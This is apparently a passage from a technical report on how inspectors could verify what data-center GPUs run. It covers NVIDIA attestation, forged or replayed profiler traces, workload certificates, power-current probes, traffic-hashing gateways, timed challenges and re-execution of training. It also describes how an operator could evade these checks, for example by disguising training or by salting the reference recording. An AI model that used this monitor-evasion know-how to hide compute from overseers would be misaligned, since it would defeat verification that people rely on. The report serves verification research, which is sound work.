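Fabrication, interception and replay all depend on the operator's control of the software between the GPU and the inspector. That control would matter less if the GPU signed its own records with a key that the operator could not read. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain such a key. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* explains that NVIDIA burns a private key into the fuses of each H100 and uses the matching public key to issue a certificate for that chip. The GPU uses the private key for attestation, in which it signs a report about the firmware it is running, but does not sign profiler records with it.

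### How attestation works

Attestation builds on secure boot and measured boot. With secure boot, a chip refuses to run firmware that its vendor has not signed. With measured boot, the chip also records what it loaded. Before each stage of the software starts, the previous stage computes a hash of it and adds that to a running measurement:

*m*ₙ = *H*(*m*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*s*ₙ)),

where *s*ₙ is the code of stage *n*. If the operator changes one byte of any stage, the final measurement no longer matches the reference value for the approved software. The chain begins with a root of trust, a part of the chip that no earlier stage can check.

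Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how this works on NVIDIA's two recent generations of data center GPU. With an inspector as the party that checks the report, the steps would be:

1. **Set the mode.** The host tells the GPU to use confidential computing and resets it, because the change takes effect only after a reset.
2. **Boot.** The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware. The firmware then erases the GPU's memory and sets up a hardware firewall before it opens the connection to the host.
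3. **Connect.** The driver and the firmware agree on a secret session key and use it to encrypt their messages.
4. **Challenge.** The inspector sends a nonce. The GPU returns the nonce and its measurements, signed with the key in its fuses.
5. **Check.** The inspector verifies the chip's certificate, makes sure that NVIDIA has not revoked it, and compares the measurements with the reference values.
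6. **Run.** The GPU starts to accept CUDA programs.

The last step does not prove that anyone did the fifth. NVIDIA (2025) says in the release notes for its confidential computing software that the driver refuses work until a "ready" flag is set, but users can set the flag by hand. An inspector therefore has to request the signed report directly rather than infer from a running job that the GPU passed.

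The GPU's report covers only the GPU. The driver runs on the host, so NVIDIA's system also needs an AMD or Intel processor that supports confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. If it is confidential, the processor stops the rest of the host from reading its memory. The processor can also produce a signed report of what the virtual machine loaded when it started.

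### What a signed report establishes

Suppose the inspector sends a nonce at 14:00 and receives a valid report from an H100. The inspector then knows that a genuine H100 signed the report after 14:00, which firmware it was running, and whether it was in confidential mode. The report does not establish where the chip is, which kernels it ran, or whether a trace that the operator hands over at 15:00 came from that chip. Attesting one machine also does not prevent a decoy job, because the operator can run the training on another.

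NVIDIA built confidential computing to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. In an inspection, the operator is often also the customer, so they can install an altered copy of CUPTI in a confidential virtual machine. The encryption will then protect that copy from outsiders, including the inspector.

To prevent this, the inspector has to approve everything in the virtual machine, including its operating system, driver, CUPTI and profiler, and compare the processor's report with that approved version. Even then, the measurements cover only what the machine loaded at startup. If the operator's program can later gain administrator rights, it can change CUPTI without changing the report.

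A small monitor outside the operator's operating system would be easier to protect. Baker and colleagues suggest using the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Some open-source hypervisors have tens of thousands of lines of code, while Linux has millions, and people have found over 1,000 security flaws in Linux in recent years. A security expert they interviewed thought such a hypervisor could be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

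### Protected or measured, but not both

An H100 can run in three modes.

| Mode | Protection | Performance counters | NVIDIA's attestation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Off | None of the confidential computing features | Available | Does not apply |
| CC-On | All features, including the firewalls | Disabled | Passes if the firmware and settings are approved |
| CC-DevTools | Partial | Available | Identifies the mode and fails |

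NVIDIA disables the counters in full mode because they could reveal what a secret program is doing, which is also why an inspector wants them. An operator serving customers must therefore choose between full mode, where it can prove that the GPU is protected, and developer mode, where it can measure the GPU's work with the counters but loses that proof.

NVIDIA's accounts differ on how much protection developer mode retains. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that all the encryption stays on and only the counters change, while NVIDIA's earlier post describes the security protections as disabled. An inspector could accept developer mode anyway, since the attestation report still identifies the chip and its firmware, but the inspector should not assume the firewalls keep the host from interfering.

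Changing the mode requires a reset, so the operator cannot switch on the counters halfway through a protected job. A measured run is at best a second run of the same program. An operator could serve customers in developer mode whenever the inspector wants measurements and train in full mode the rest of the time. NVIDIA intends developer mode to reproduce the workflow of full mode so that engineers can find bottlenecks, so an inspector could still use the measured run as a reference and check whether the protected job takes about as long for the same declared work.

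### Whether tracing works in full mode

A profiler trace needs timestamps and launch details, not performance counters, so disabling the counters does not by itself rule out tracing. NVIDIA's documentation nevertheless suggests that an inspector should not expect a kernel trace from a GPU in full mode:

- NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* lists Nsight Systems, its main tracing tool, among the developer tools that firewalls block in confidential mode.
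- NVIDIA's *Known Issues* page for Nsight Compute rules out profiling in any confidential computing mode. This is stricter than the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, in which developer mode makes the counters available.
- The August 2025 release notes exclude Nsight profiling from the mode that joins eight Hopper GPUs. They also list as unsupported the CUDA function with which a program measures the time between two points in the GPU's work, on Hopper and Blackwell alike.

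However, according to NVIDIA's *CUPTI Release Notes*, CUDA 12.9 added activity records for key rotation, when a confidential GPU pauses its traffic to change encryption keys. NVIDIA added them so that profilers could account for these pauses, so some tracing presumably works in some confidential setups. NVIDIA does not specify whether tracing works in full mode, or whether kernel records are available alongside the rotation records. For the first general release on the H100, NVIDIA (2024) promised only "basic use of the Developer Tools."

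An inspector should test the exact combination of GPU, driver and CUPTI version before an agreement relies on it. Until a test shows otherwise, the inspector should treat an Nsight Systems trace and a valid full-mode report as contradictory if they cover the same GPU and minutes, and the operator should have to explain how they collected both.

### The cost of protection on large jobs

Training a large model takes many GPUs, but in August 2025 NVIDIA's software allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential virtual machine. Hopper had a mode for eight, but it left the traffic between them unencrypted. Support has since grown. A user in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* reports working systems with eight B200s on the 590 series of drivers, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes confidential computing across whole racks of its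 newer Vera Rubin chips.

Full mode slows serving much less than it slows training across servers. NVIDIA reports protected inference at up to 98% of the unprotected speed on Blackwell. But confidential mode does not support GPUDirect RDMA, which lets network cards read GPU memory directly, so traffic between servers has to pass through the host. NVIDIA measured about 4 GB/s between an H100 and its host with encryption. If each GPU in the 8-billion-parameter example had to send its 14 GB of gradients at that rate, one exchange would take 3.5 seconds, and the two exchanges in each step would take longer than the original four-second step.

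An agreement requiring full mode would therefore slow large training runs on H100s while barely affecting serving. The effect may not last, because Blackwell GPUs can use faster inline encryption with compatible processors.

### Three hardware requirements

A GPU could in principle be both protected and measured if trusted hardware collected the measurements and sent them to the inspector. Rahman and Tajdari list three things their classifier would need before anyone could rely on its telemetry, and the same requirements apply to traces.

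| Requirement | Forgery it stops | What NVIDIA GPUs have now |
|---|---|---|
| **Tamper-resistant read path.** The monitor reads values from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as a protected area next to the GPU's firmware. | Interception, in which the operator's software returns false values | Signed firmware, but the host's driver handles the readings |
| **Authenticated channel.** A key in the hardware signs the readings together with a nonce. | Editing or substituting data on the way to the inspector, and replay of old readings | A suitable key, which signs only attestation reports |
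| **Secure boot of the monitor.** Attestation covers the monitoring program, its classifier and its analysis code. | Replacing the monitor with one that labels everything as inference | Attested virtual machines that could hold such a monitor |

Attested profiling needs a hardware key, a tamper-proof read path and a secure channel to the inspector. If the operator can tamper with the read path, the hardware key will sign false values. If only the channel is missing, a genuine monitor will produce correct readings, but the operator can replace them before the inspector sees them.

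A trace contains far more data than Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings per second, but the chip would only have to sign one hash of it per minute. Assembling the complete record inside the protected area is harder, because CUPTI currently does that on the host.

Even a perfect implementation would still pass on misleading kernel names and true records of re-sent requests.

### Workload certificates

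Baker and colleagues propose going beyond measurements by having trusted system software check the operator's account of each job. Secure boot would ensure that this software is present on the operator's chips. When loading a job, the operator declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights, training data and user data will be. The system software then examines the code and the running data to check whether the declaration is true. During training, for example, the weights should be included in exchanges between GPUs and be the main output at the end.

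The software has to record activity inside the cluster, because an operator could hide trained weights in an innocent-looking output and get them past a check of what leaves the cluster. The software signs a certificate for the record, and the inspector can test the record later, either in a facility that both sides trust or through confidential computing. The test could return only a few bits, such as pass or fail, so the inspector would not have to see the operator's code or model.

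Certificates are useful only if the operator cannot hide some of them. Baker and colleagues describe four ways to prevent this:

- **A stored count.** Each chip keeps a count of its certificates in memory that the operator cannot change. If the count was 412 at the last inspection and is 431 now, the operator has to produce 19 certificates. The system software signs the count with a fresh nonce, so the operator cannot submit an old one.
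- **Continuous power.** The chip keeps the certificates in ordinary memory and proves that it has not lost power, for instance by returning a password that the inspector gave it at startup.
- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate includes the GPU-hours that the job used, so a hidden certificate leaves a gap in the site's total.
- **Licensing.** A chip loses some of its functions unless the inspector regularly confirms receipt of its certificates.

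An operator might instead restart the chips with other firmware between inspections. One countermeasure is a hardware counter that increases on every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. At 1,980 MHz, a 64-bit counter would take about 295 years to wrap around to zero, so the operator could not hide an hour of training by forcing it to wrap. The operator could also connect compliant chips to chips that lack the system software. To prevent this, each chip would check its neighbors' certificates before working with them.

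A certificate would protect against renamed kernels better than a trace because the check would cover the code itself, but this check does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues list verifying a workload's code despite deliberate obfuscation among the open research problems, along with developing suitable security hardware and getting chip designers to adopt it.

### Proving that a GPU runs the right code without a hardware key

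Before GPUs with confidential computing were available, researchers tried to attest GPU code through timing alone. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) describes a program for NVIDIA's A100 that computes a checksum of its own code. The verifier runs in a protected area of the host's Intel processor and sends the GPU a random challenge. The GPU must return the right checksum within a time limit. The program keeps the whole chip busy, so any extra instructions an attacker adds should make the checksum arrive late.

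In the best version, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0009. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 0.4964 seconds. Adding a single instruction that does nothing raised the minimum time to 0.4966 seconds, just over the limit. After a successful check, the verifier and the GPU share a secret key, and the GPU can run a verified kernel at normal speed.

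That version lacks a defense against an attacker who runs an altered copy of the program while computing the checksum of the original. Adding the defense reduced the program to 75% of the GPU's peak performance, and Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that the defense makes added instructions harder to detect. They think a GPU vendor could solve this.

The narrow time limit may also be impractical in a large data center. It is only 0.47% above the average time, which is less than the variation Golden and colleagues measured between runs of one matrix multiplication on the same GPU.

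*SAGE* also depends on a trusted GPU driver, which an inspected operator controls, and assumes that the attacker has no faster GPU for computing the checksum. An operator with newer chips could violate that assumption. Still, the design shows that a verifier can establish a secret with a GPU without relying on a key from the manufacturer.

*ShadowScope* monitors a program after it has started. It places small marker kernels before and after each kernel it checks and collects counter readings in between. It compares the pattern of readings with reference runs and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. The paper reports tests against four kinds of attack on two NVIDIA GPUs, the V100 and the RTX 4060.

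| Attack | Detected on average | False alarms on average |
|---|---|---|
| Redirecting a kernel to other code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping part of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Corrupting GPU memory | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down GPU memory | 100% | 4% |

False alarms reached 25% on one sorting program because its kernels finished before the counters could provide enough readings. The tests also assumed that the attacker was remote and had no special privileges, and that nobody could tamper with the counters. Neither assumption holds for an operator with full control of the host.

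The hardware design, ShadowScope⁺, is more relevant to inspections. It adds a small unit to the GPU that compares the counters with the reference inside the chip and can stop a suspicious kernel. In simulations based on a much older GPU, it slowed programs by 4.6% on average and increased the chip's area by 0.03%. The counter readings don't have to leave the chip, so a GPU with such a unit could check its work without exposing the details that full mode hides.

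An inspector would still have to supply the reference patterns. In the current design, the host loads them into the GPU's memory, so an operator could load a reference recorded from training.

### An operator who holds the chips

All these schemes require the inspector to trust a device that the operator can take apart. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's system is meant to address basic physical attacks but not sophisticated ones. That scope is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears a dishonest technician, but a state under inspection could have months of undisturbed access and its own laboratories. Ivanov and colleagues note that attackers have extracted secrets from hardware before and that new attacks have helped push vendors to abandon earlier confidential computing technologies.

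An operator who extracted the key from one GPU could sign false attestation reports that appear to come from that chip. Each H100 has its own key, so this would not compromise the others. The inspector could check whether the same chip identity appears in two places and, if it does, ask for its certificate to be revoked.

An alliance between the operator and the chip's designer would be much worse. NVIDIA signs the firmware, issues the certificates, decides which ones to revoke, and runs the service it recommends for checking reports. If the United States were the inspected party, a Chinese inspector would have to trust an American company for all of this. An American inspector at a site with Huawei's Ascend chips would similarly have to trust a Chinese company. Baker and colleagues add that malicious firmware could report false measurements of itself, in which case a valid signature would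 prove little.

They suggest that the two sides create the reference measurements together by simulating a compliant startup, and publish the designs of the security hardware. To check that real chips match those designs, the inspector could take a random sample, remove the layers one by one, and scan them under an electron microscope. If 5% of the chips were altered, the inspector would have to destroy 59 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would cost about $1.8 million before any laboratory work. The inspector would also have to examine the published design, because it could contain a backdoor.

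Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with instruments that belong to a plant's operator. Sandia National Laboratories and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System so that inspectors could use data from these instruments without relying on the operator's computers. A device close to the instrument copies the data, signs the copy and sends it to the inspectors, while the original continues to the operator's system. The signature protects the data only after the device has signed it, so the inspectors must still trust the instrument itself. Inspectors could attach a similar device to a data center's power meter, but a GPU's kernel timings originate inside the chip, where only its designer can add one.

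## Checking a trace against measurements the operator does not control

A false trace constrains the operator only where it has to match something the operator did not write. If the operator trains the 8-billion-parameter model and hands over a fabricated serving trace, the GPUs' current draw still changes every four seconds, when the optimizer runs. The text that the model would have sent to users, according to the trace, also never leaves the building. To remove these contradictions, the operator has to change what the GPUs do.

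An inspector can check a trace against power supply measurements, the traffic entering and leaving the site, the GPUs' responses to timed challenges, and the results of re-running declared work.

### The current that one GPU draws

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether an inspector could recognize training from power supply measurements alone. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field around a cable, onto the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. In their scenario, the operator can run anything on the GPU, but the inspector owns the probe, and its readings never pass through the operator's software as host telemetry does. The probe recorded the current about ten million times per second, for five seconds at a time.

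The 930 genuine recordings cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and copying memory. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded each model ten times during inference and ten times in each of three forms of training. A random forest first decided whether a recording was AI work, and then whether it was training or inference. It relied mostly on how the signal was spread across frequencies and ignored the total current. On models it had not seen before, it was right 97% of the time, compared with 54.8% for labeling everything as training.

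During the optimizer update, the chip's arithmetic units mostly wait for memory, so the current drops briefly. This drop reveals that the chip is training. A much slower instrument would also work, since accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 samples per second.

Gargiulo and Kulp then added 680 recordings of disguised training, 170 for each general class of disguise.

| General class of disguise | Detected by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detected by a classifier that had seen the other three classes | Lost training throughput |
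|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out the optimizer update | 100% | 100% | 28.1–55.8% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% | 39.1–41.7% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48.1–56.2% |
| Mixing training of a small part of the model with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 33.8–69.3% |

Detection in the last row rose to 98–100% with an extra rule that checks for the brief drop in current. The throughput figures come from four of the models. At those losses, 2,000 hidden GPUs would do the work of about 610 to 1,440. The probe therefore makes hidden training considerably less efficient even when a disguise succeeds.

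The experiment used a single GPU, so it is unknown whether the classifier would work on other chips. The inference recordings contained only prompt reading, which resembles prefill, and no decoding. Every training recording contained at least one complete update. But in the job on more than 64,000 GPUs that Golden and colleagues measured, a step took about 19 seconds, so most five-second recordings of it would contain no update.

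Results from another set of recordings suggest that the classifier does not transfer easily. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* took two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and applied them to recordings from the same type of GPU, made with a different sampling rate and filtering. The classifier trained on disguises labeled all of the permitted prefill as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4% of the prefill but missed every window of one hidden training run.

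### Comparing the current with recordings of permitted work

An inspector can avoid the transfer problem by recording the operator's permitted work on the GPU under inspection and raising an alarm at anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* tests this method on 23.4 hours of current from one H200, which ran a small model with 168 million parameters. The detector learned only from decoding, prefill and idling, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. On the test day it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

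In one disguise, training ran beside a serving job on the same GPU. A profiler attached only to the serving process would produce a true trace with no training in it, but the detector flagged every window. However, an alarm shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, since undeclared non-AI work also set off the detector almost continuously.

The operator's best target is the reference recording of permitted work. The detector scores how unusual each window is and sets its alarm level so that 5% of the windows in that recording score higher. If training makes up 5% of the recording, the alarm level rises into the range of scores that training produces. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 permitted ones hid one training run completely. It also made alarms on permitted work rarer, so a low alarm rate may mean that the detector is broken.

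The inspector should witness the reference recording, to make sure it contains no training, and repeat it on several days. With references from a few minutes of a single day's work, the detector flagged 29% of the permitted decoding on other days. The inspector also needs to test the detector with known training. Ordinary training is too easy a test, because the detector still flagged it in over 99% of windows after the 18 added windows had made the detector miss the hidden run.

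### Power readings for a whole site

A meter on the building's supply needs much less equipment than a probe on every GPU. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When many GPUs train together, they all calculate and then all exchange data, so the site's power rises and falls once per training step. The rhythm drifts as slow or hot chips delay the rest, and their detector tracks this drift. At two readings per second, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

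The best disguise varied the amount of work per step and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of these runs. In a small experiment on a real GPU, this disguise needed 93% more computation to train a model equally well.

These detection rates come entirely from simulated power data, with training steps of about 0.7 to 2 seconds. They do not show how well the meter would detect the four-second steps of the 8-billion-parameter example. Some permitted work, such as large batches of offline inference, can have a rhythm similar to training and would cause false alarms.

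Power is also a poor guide to the amount of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that an A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation for 16-bit matrix multiplication, depending mainly on the numbers it multiplied. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure, so if the declared work used less energy, the operator could use the rest for hidden work. In the worst case, a correct energy total could conceal 1.16 times as much computation as the GPU could do at the declared precision in the whole period, a figure that can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a faster number format. In an actual test with matched energy totals, the researchers hid computation equal to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity.

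Power readings can expose a fabricated, renamed or replayed serving trace if the GPU was actually training. They do not help against re-sent requests, because the GPU does real serving work. They also would not reveal that a decoy service uses more GPUs than it needs, and a probe on one GPU cannot detect training on another.

### Hashing the traffic at the edge of a site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that all traffic between a data center and the outside world would have to pass through. The gateway would hash every group of packets and send the hashes to the inspector, while the operator keeps the text. Nobody has built the device yet. The researchers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

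The inspector later picks some hashes at random. For each one, the operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a facility that the inspector trusts and that keeps the text secret. The facility runs the declared model on the prompts, rebuilds the packets and recalculates the hash. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets with one token each, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the facility must re-run both prompts. Covering more packets with each hash saves storage but requires more computation per check.

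If each hash covers a fixed number of packets, the inspector can check the claimed serving volume by counting packets without reading them. Streaming services wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. In the example of the 10,000-GPU site, 8,000 GPUs serve a model at 12,800 tokens per second each, and the operator covers the other 2,000 with copied traces. The traces then imply 25.6 GB of outgoing traffic per second, but only about 20.5 GB passes through the gateway.

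The operator could make up the difference with meaningless packets, but random checks would probably find them. To avoid detection, the operator would have to generate the text with the declared model, which would use the chips meant for training.

The volume test exposes fabricated and replayed traces of a service with outside customers. It is much weaker for a service that reads long documents and returns only a score. It fails if the operator spreads real traffic over more GPUs than necessary or re-sends old requests from outside the site, because the gateway then counts as many tokens as the traces imply.

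Hidden training can also run behind the gateway without producing outside traffic. Cankaya and colleagues mainly want to stop the operator from getting the results out. The gateway would overwrite packet fields that could carry secret messages and release packets on a fixed schedule. The largest remaining leak is in the models' answers. Re-running a prompt does not always produce exactly the same text, so the facility has to tolerate small differences, which can carry about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the leak would be 40 megabits per second, enough to send out the 16 GB of weights in the 8-billion-parameter example in under an hour. Cankaya and colleagues think exactly reproducible inference could close most of this gap.

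Taps on the internal network would observe training more directly. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept the data exchanged between chips and check it against the declared work. A full exchange of gradients in every step would be hard to reconcile with a trace that shows the chips serving a model. However, the strongest versions would require redesigned hardware next to the chips.

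### Timed challenges

If an inspector sends a GPU a puzzle that should take one second, a late answer suggests that the chip was busy or that the operator solved the puzzle elsewhere. In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues published tests of four such probes. The competing work in these tests was language models running on the same GPU.

| Probe | Part of the GPU it occupies | Measured response to competing work |
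|---|---|---|
| Searching for an input whose hash falls below a target | General-purpose cores and memory | On a T4, a small data center GPU, a 9 GB model delayed the answers more than a 2 GB one |
| A chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result | General-purpose cores | On a T4, answers took longer when a model competed for the same cores |
| A puzzle made of large matrix multiplications | Tensor cores, the units that do most AI arithmetic | On an H100, larger models caused longer delays |
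| Hashing a large block of random data stored on the GPU | GPU memory | On an H100, a model too large for the remaining memory pushed part of the block out and delayed the answer |

The hash search needs many repetitions because its duration depends on chance. Its times follow an exponential distribution, so about 5% of honest answers take more than three times the average. The average time over 100 answers still has a standard error of 10%. The chain of calculations varies much less in duration because its number of steps is fixed.

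For the memory probe, the inspector fills part of the GPU's memory with random data that the operator cannot compress. At an unpredictable time, the inspector sends a nonce, and the GPU has to read the data in an unpredictable order to calculate a hash. If the operator has moved the data to the host to make room, every read crosses a slower link. With 60 GB of data on an H100, this delayed the response by more than 350 milliseconds.

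A block of that size would also limit honest work. It leaves 20 GB of an H100's 80 GB, and the weights of the 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB of that. The remaining 4 GB can store about 7,700 tokens of earlier text, or 120 for each of 64 requests. A 40 GB block would leave room for about 46,000 tokens and still keep out the example training job, which needs 44 GB per GPU. An operator could make the job fit by spreading it over more GPUs.

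The other three probes keep part of the GPU busy, so they use more power and slow the service noticeably. Inspectors would probably use them for short tests.

An inspector can check that a trace recorded during a challenge contains the probe's kernels, and that the delay in answering fits the amount of other work in the trace. If the trace shows an idle GPU but the answer comes back late, the operator has to explain the delay. The probes are therefore most useful against false claims that a GPU is idle or has free memory.

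These puzzles are much weaker against an operator who pauses the hidden training to answer them. The operator could also pass the puzzle to another GPU. Monfared and colleagues describe a way to recognize a GPU's model from its rounding errors, but it does not distinguish one H100 from another. They consider this acceptable for their purposes, but it is a serious problem for an inspector worried about decoys. Challenging all the GPUs at once would help to solve it.

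Monfared and colleagues stress that their measurements indicate activity but do not prove what a GPU computed. They did not set alarm thresholds or measure error rates. Their competing jobs also ran inference, so a late answer would not show that the other work was training.

### Re-running parts of the declared work

Power readings and challenges reveal little about whether a declared job took place, but an inspector can check by repeating part of it. For a training job, the operator saves checkpoints along with the code and the data used between them, and sends the inspector hashes of everything. The inspector then picks a segment between two consecutive checkpoints, and a trusted cluster reruns it from the first checkpoint and compares the resulting weights with the second.

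Placing checkpoints closer together makes checking faster but requires more storage. Suppose the operator declares a permitted training job that runs for 30 days on eight GPUs, or 648,000 steps of four seconds. With a 96 GB checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the operator has to store 62 TB. Checking 59 of the 648 segments gives at least a 95% chance of finding a false one if 5% are false, and takes the trusted cluster about 66 hours on eight similar GPUs. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the same number of checks would take 39 minutes, but the checkpoints would take up 6.2 petabytes.

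The trusted cluster can also profile the repeated segment. This gives the inspector a reference trace with known kernel names, and a measured time to use in compute accounting instead of an assumed efficiency.

Re-execution makes power readings more informative too, since the inspector can measure how much energy the declared work needs. In their study of power draw, Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the worst-case hidden computation from 1.16 to 0.34 times the GPU's capacity. The estimate assumes that the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work, because energy per operation depends on voltage, which varies with clock speed. If the inspector doesn't know the clock speed, the figure stays near 1. No method of measuring clock speed independently is ready for use.

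Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, the best-known scheme of this kind, in 2021. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) cites two later papers that showed how to construct false training logs that pass the proof-of-learning check using less compute than honest training. Passing the check therefore does not prove that the trainer did the work.

Later schemes try to repair or replace it. *SciCheck* combines re-execution with statistics about the gradients at each step. Re-execution caught fabricated runs that replayed genuine statistics, but none of the statistical detectors the researchers tried rated those runs as more unusual than honest ones. Checking only a trace's statistical properties could therefore miss a forgery. The chance of finding a fabricated segment follows the same formula as for opening hashed trace minutes, provided the trainer commits to the whole run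 before learning which segments the verifier will pick.

Nguyen and colleagues tested only models with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Each re-execution check took under 1.5 seconds, but the statistical part requires the verifier to train a model of their own. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as one training run, which would be impractical for a large language model.

*Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a check that every update starts from the weights and optimizer data that the previous update produced, which stops a trainer from joining genuine pieces of different runs. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients and allows for small numerical differences, because training software optimized for speed rarely gives exactly the same result twice. Baker and colleagues still list testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open research problem.

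Re-execution can expose a fabricated account of a declared job, and it gives the inspector something to compare renamed kernels with. It cannot find a job the operator never declared. It also does not establish when the original work took place, so the operator could resubmit an old job unless the inspector already has its hashes.

### Practical burdens of independent measurement

Someone has to install the probes and make sure the operator does not move them. The H200 in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment is a card with its own supply cable, and GPUs mounted on a shared board would need a different measuring point. Even on this card, the probe misses the current the GPU draws through its slot. At 38,000 two-byte samples per second, probes on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 66 TB of data per day. The gateway also requires a physical search, because one unmonitored cable or radio link would bypass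 it.

The operator has a motive to tamper with the measuring instruments, and the inspector has a motive to hide spying equipment in them. Baker and colleagues suggest putting devices that both sides have vetted inside tamper-proof enclosures. The gateway design tries to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust. Passive optical splitters give the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the gateway needs.

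Confidentiality limits how much the inspector can measure. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that recovered model architectures and weights from physical signals, so an operator may refuse a fast probe. A slower one reveals less and may be nearly as useful for recognizing training. The inspector could also agree to analyze the recordings inside a trusted cluster that releases only the result.

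Hashes can also leak text if each one covers very little text. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialized chip could try about 5 × 10²⁰ possibilities in a month, enough to guess a likely sequence of up to about seven tokens. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet or using one hash for a larger group of packets.

**Matching clocks.** To compare a trace with a probe's recording, the inspector has to know how their clocks line up. At the drift rate in the earlier two-server example, the clocks would differ by 12 milliseconds after ten minutes, which is more than two decode steps. The inspector cannot simply slide the recordings until they fit, because decode steps look so alike that an alignment off by exactly one step would seem right. The freedom to adjust the clocks would also make it easier for a false trace to pass.

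The inspector can have the GPU run an irregular series of short bursts at the beginning and end of each trace, choosing the pattern at that moment. The bursts appear in both the trace and the current, which gives the inspector two fixed points for converting one clock to the other. The operator then cannot shift or stretch the records between those points to match the current.

Network records allow only a coarser comparison. In one configuration, the gateway holds packets for up to 10 milliseconds, or two decode steps, before releasing them. An inspector can still use the records to check the number of tokens per second in a trace, but not the timing of an individual kernel.
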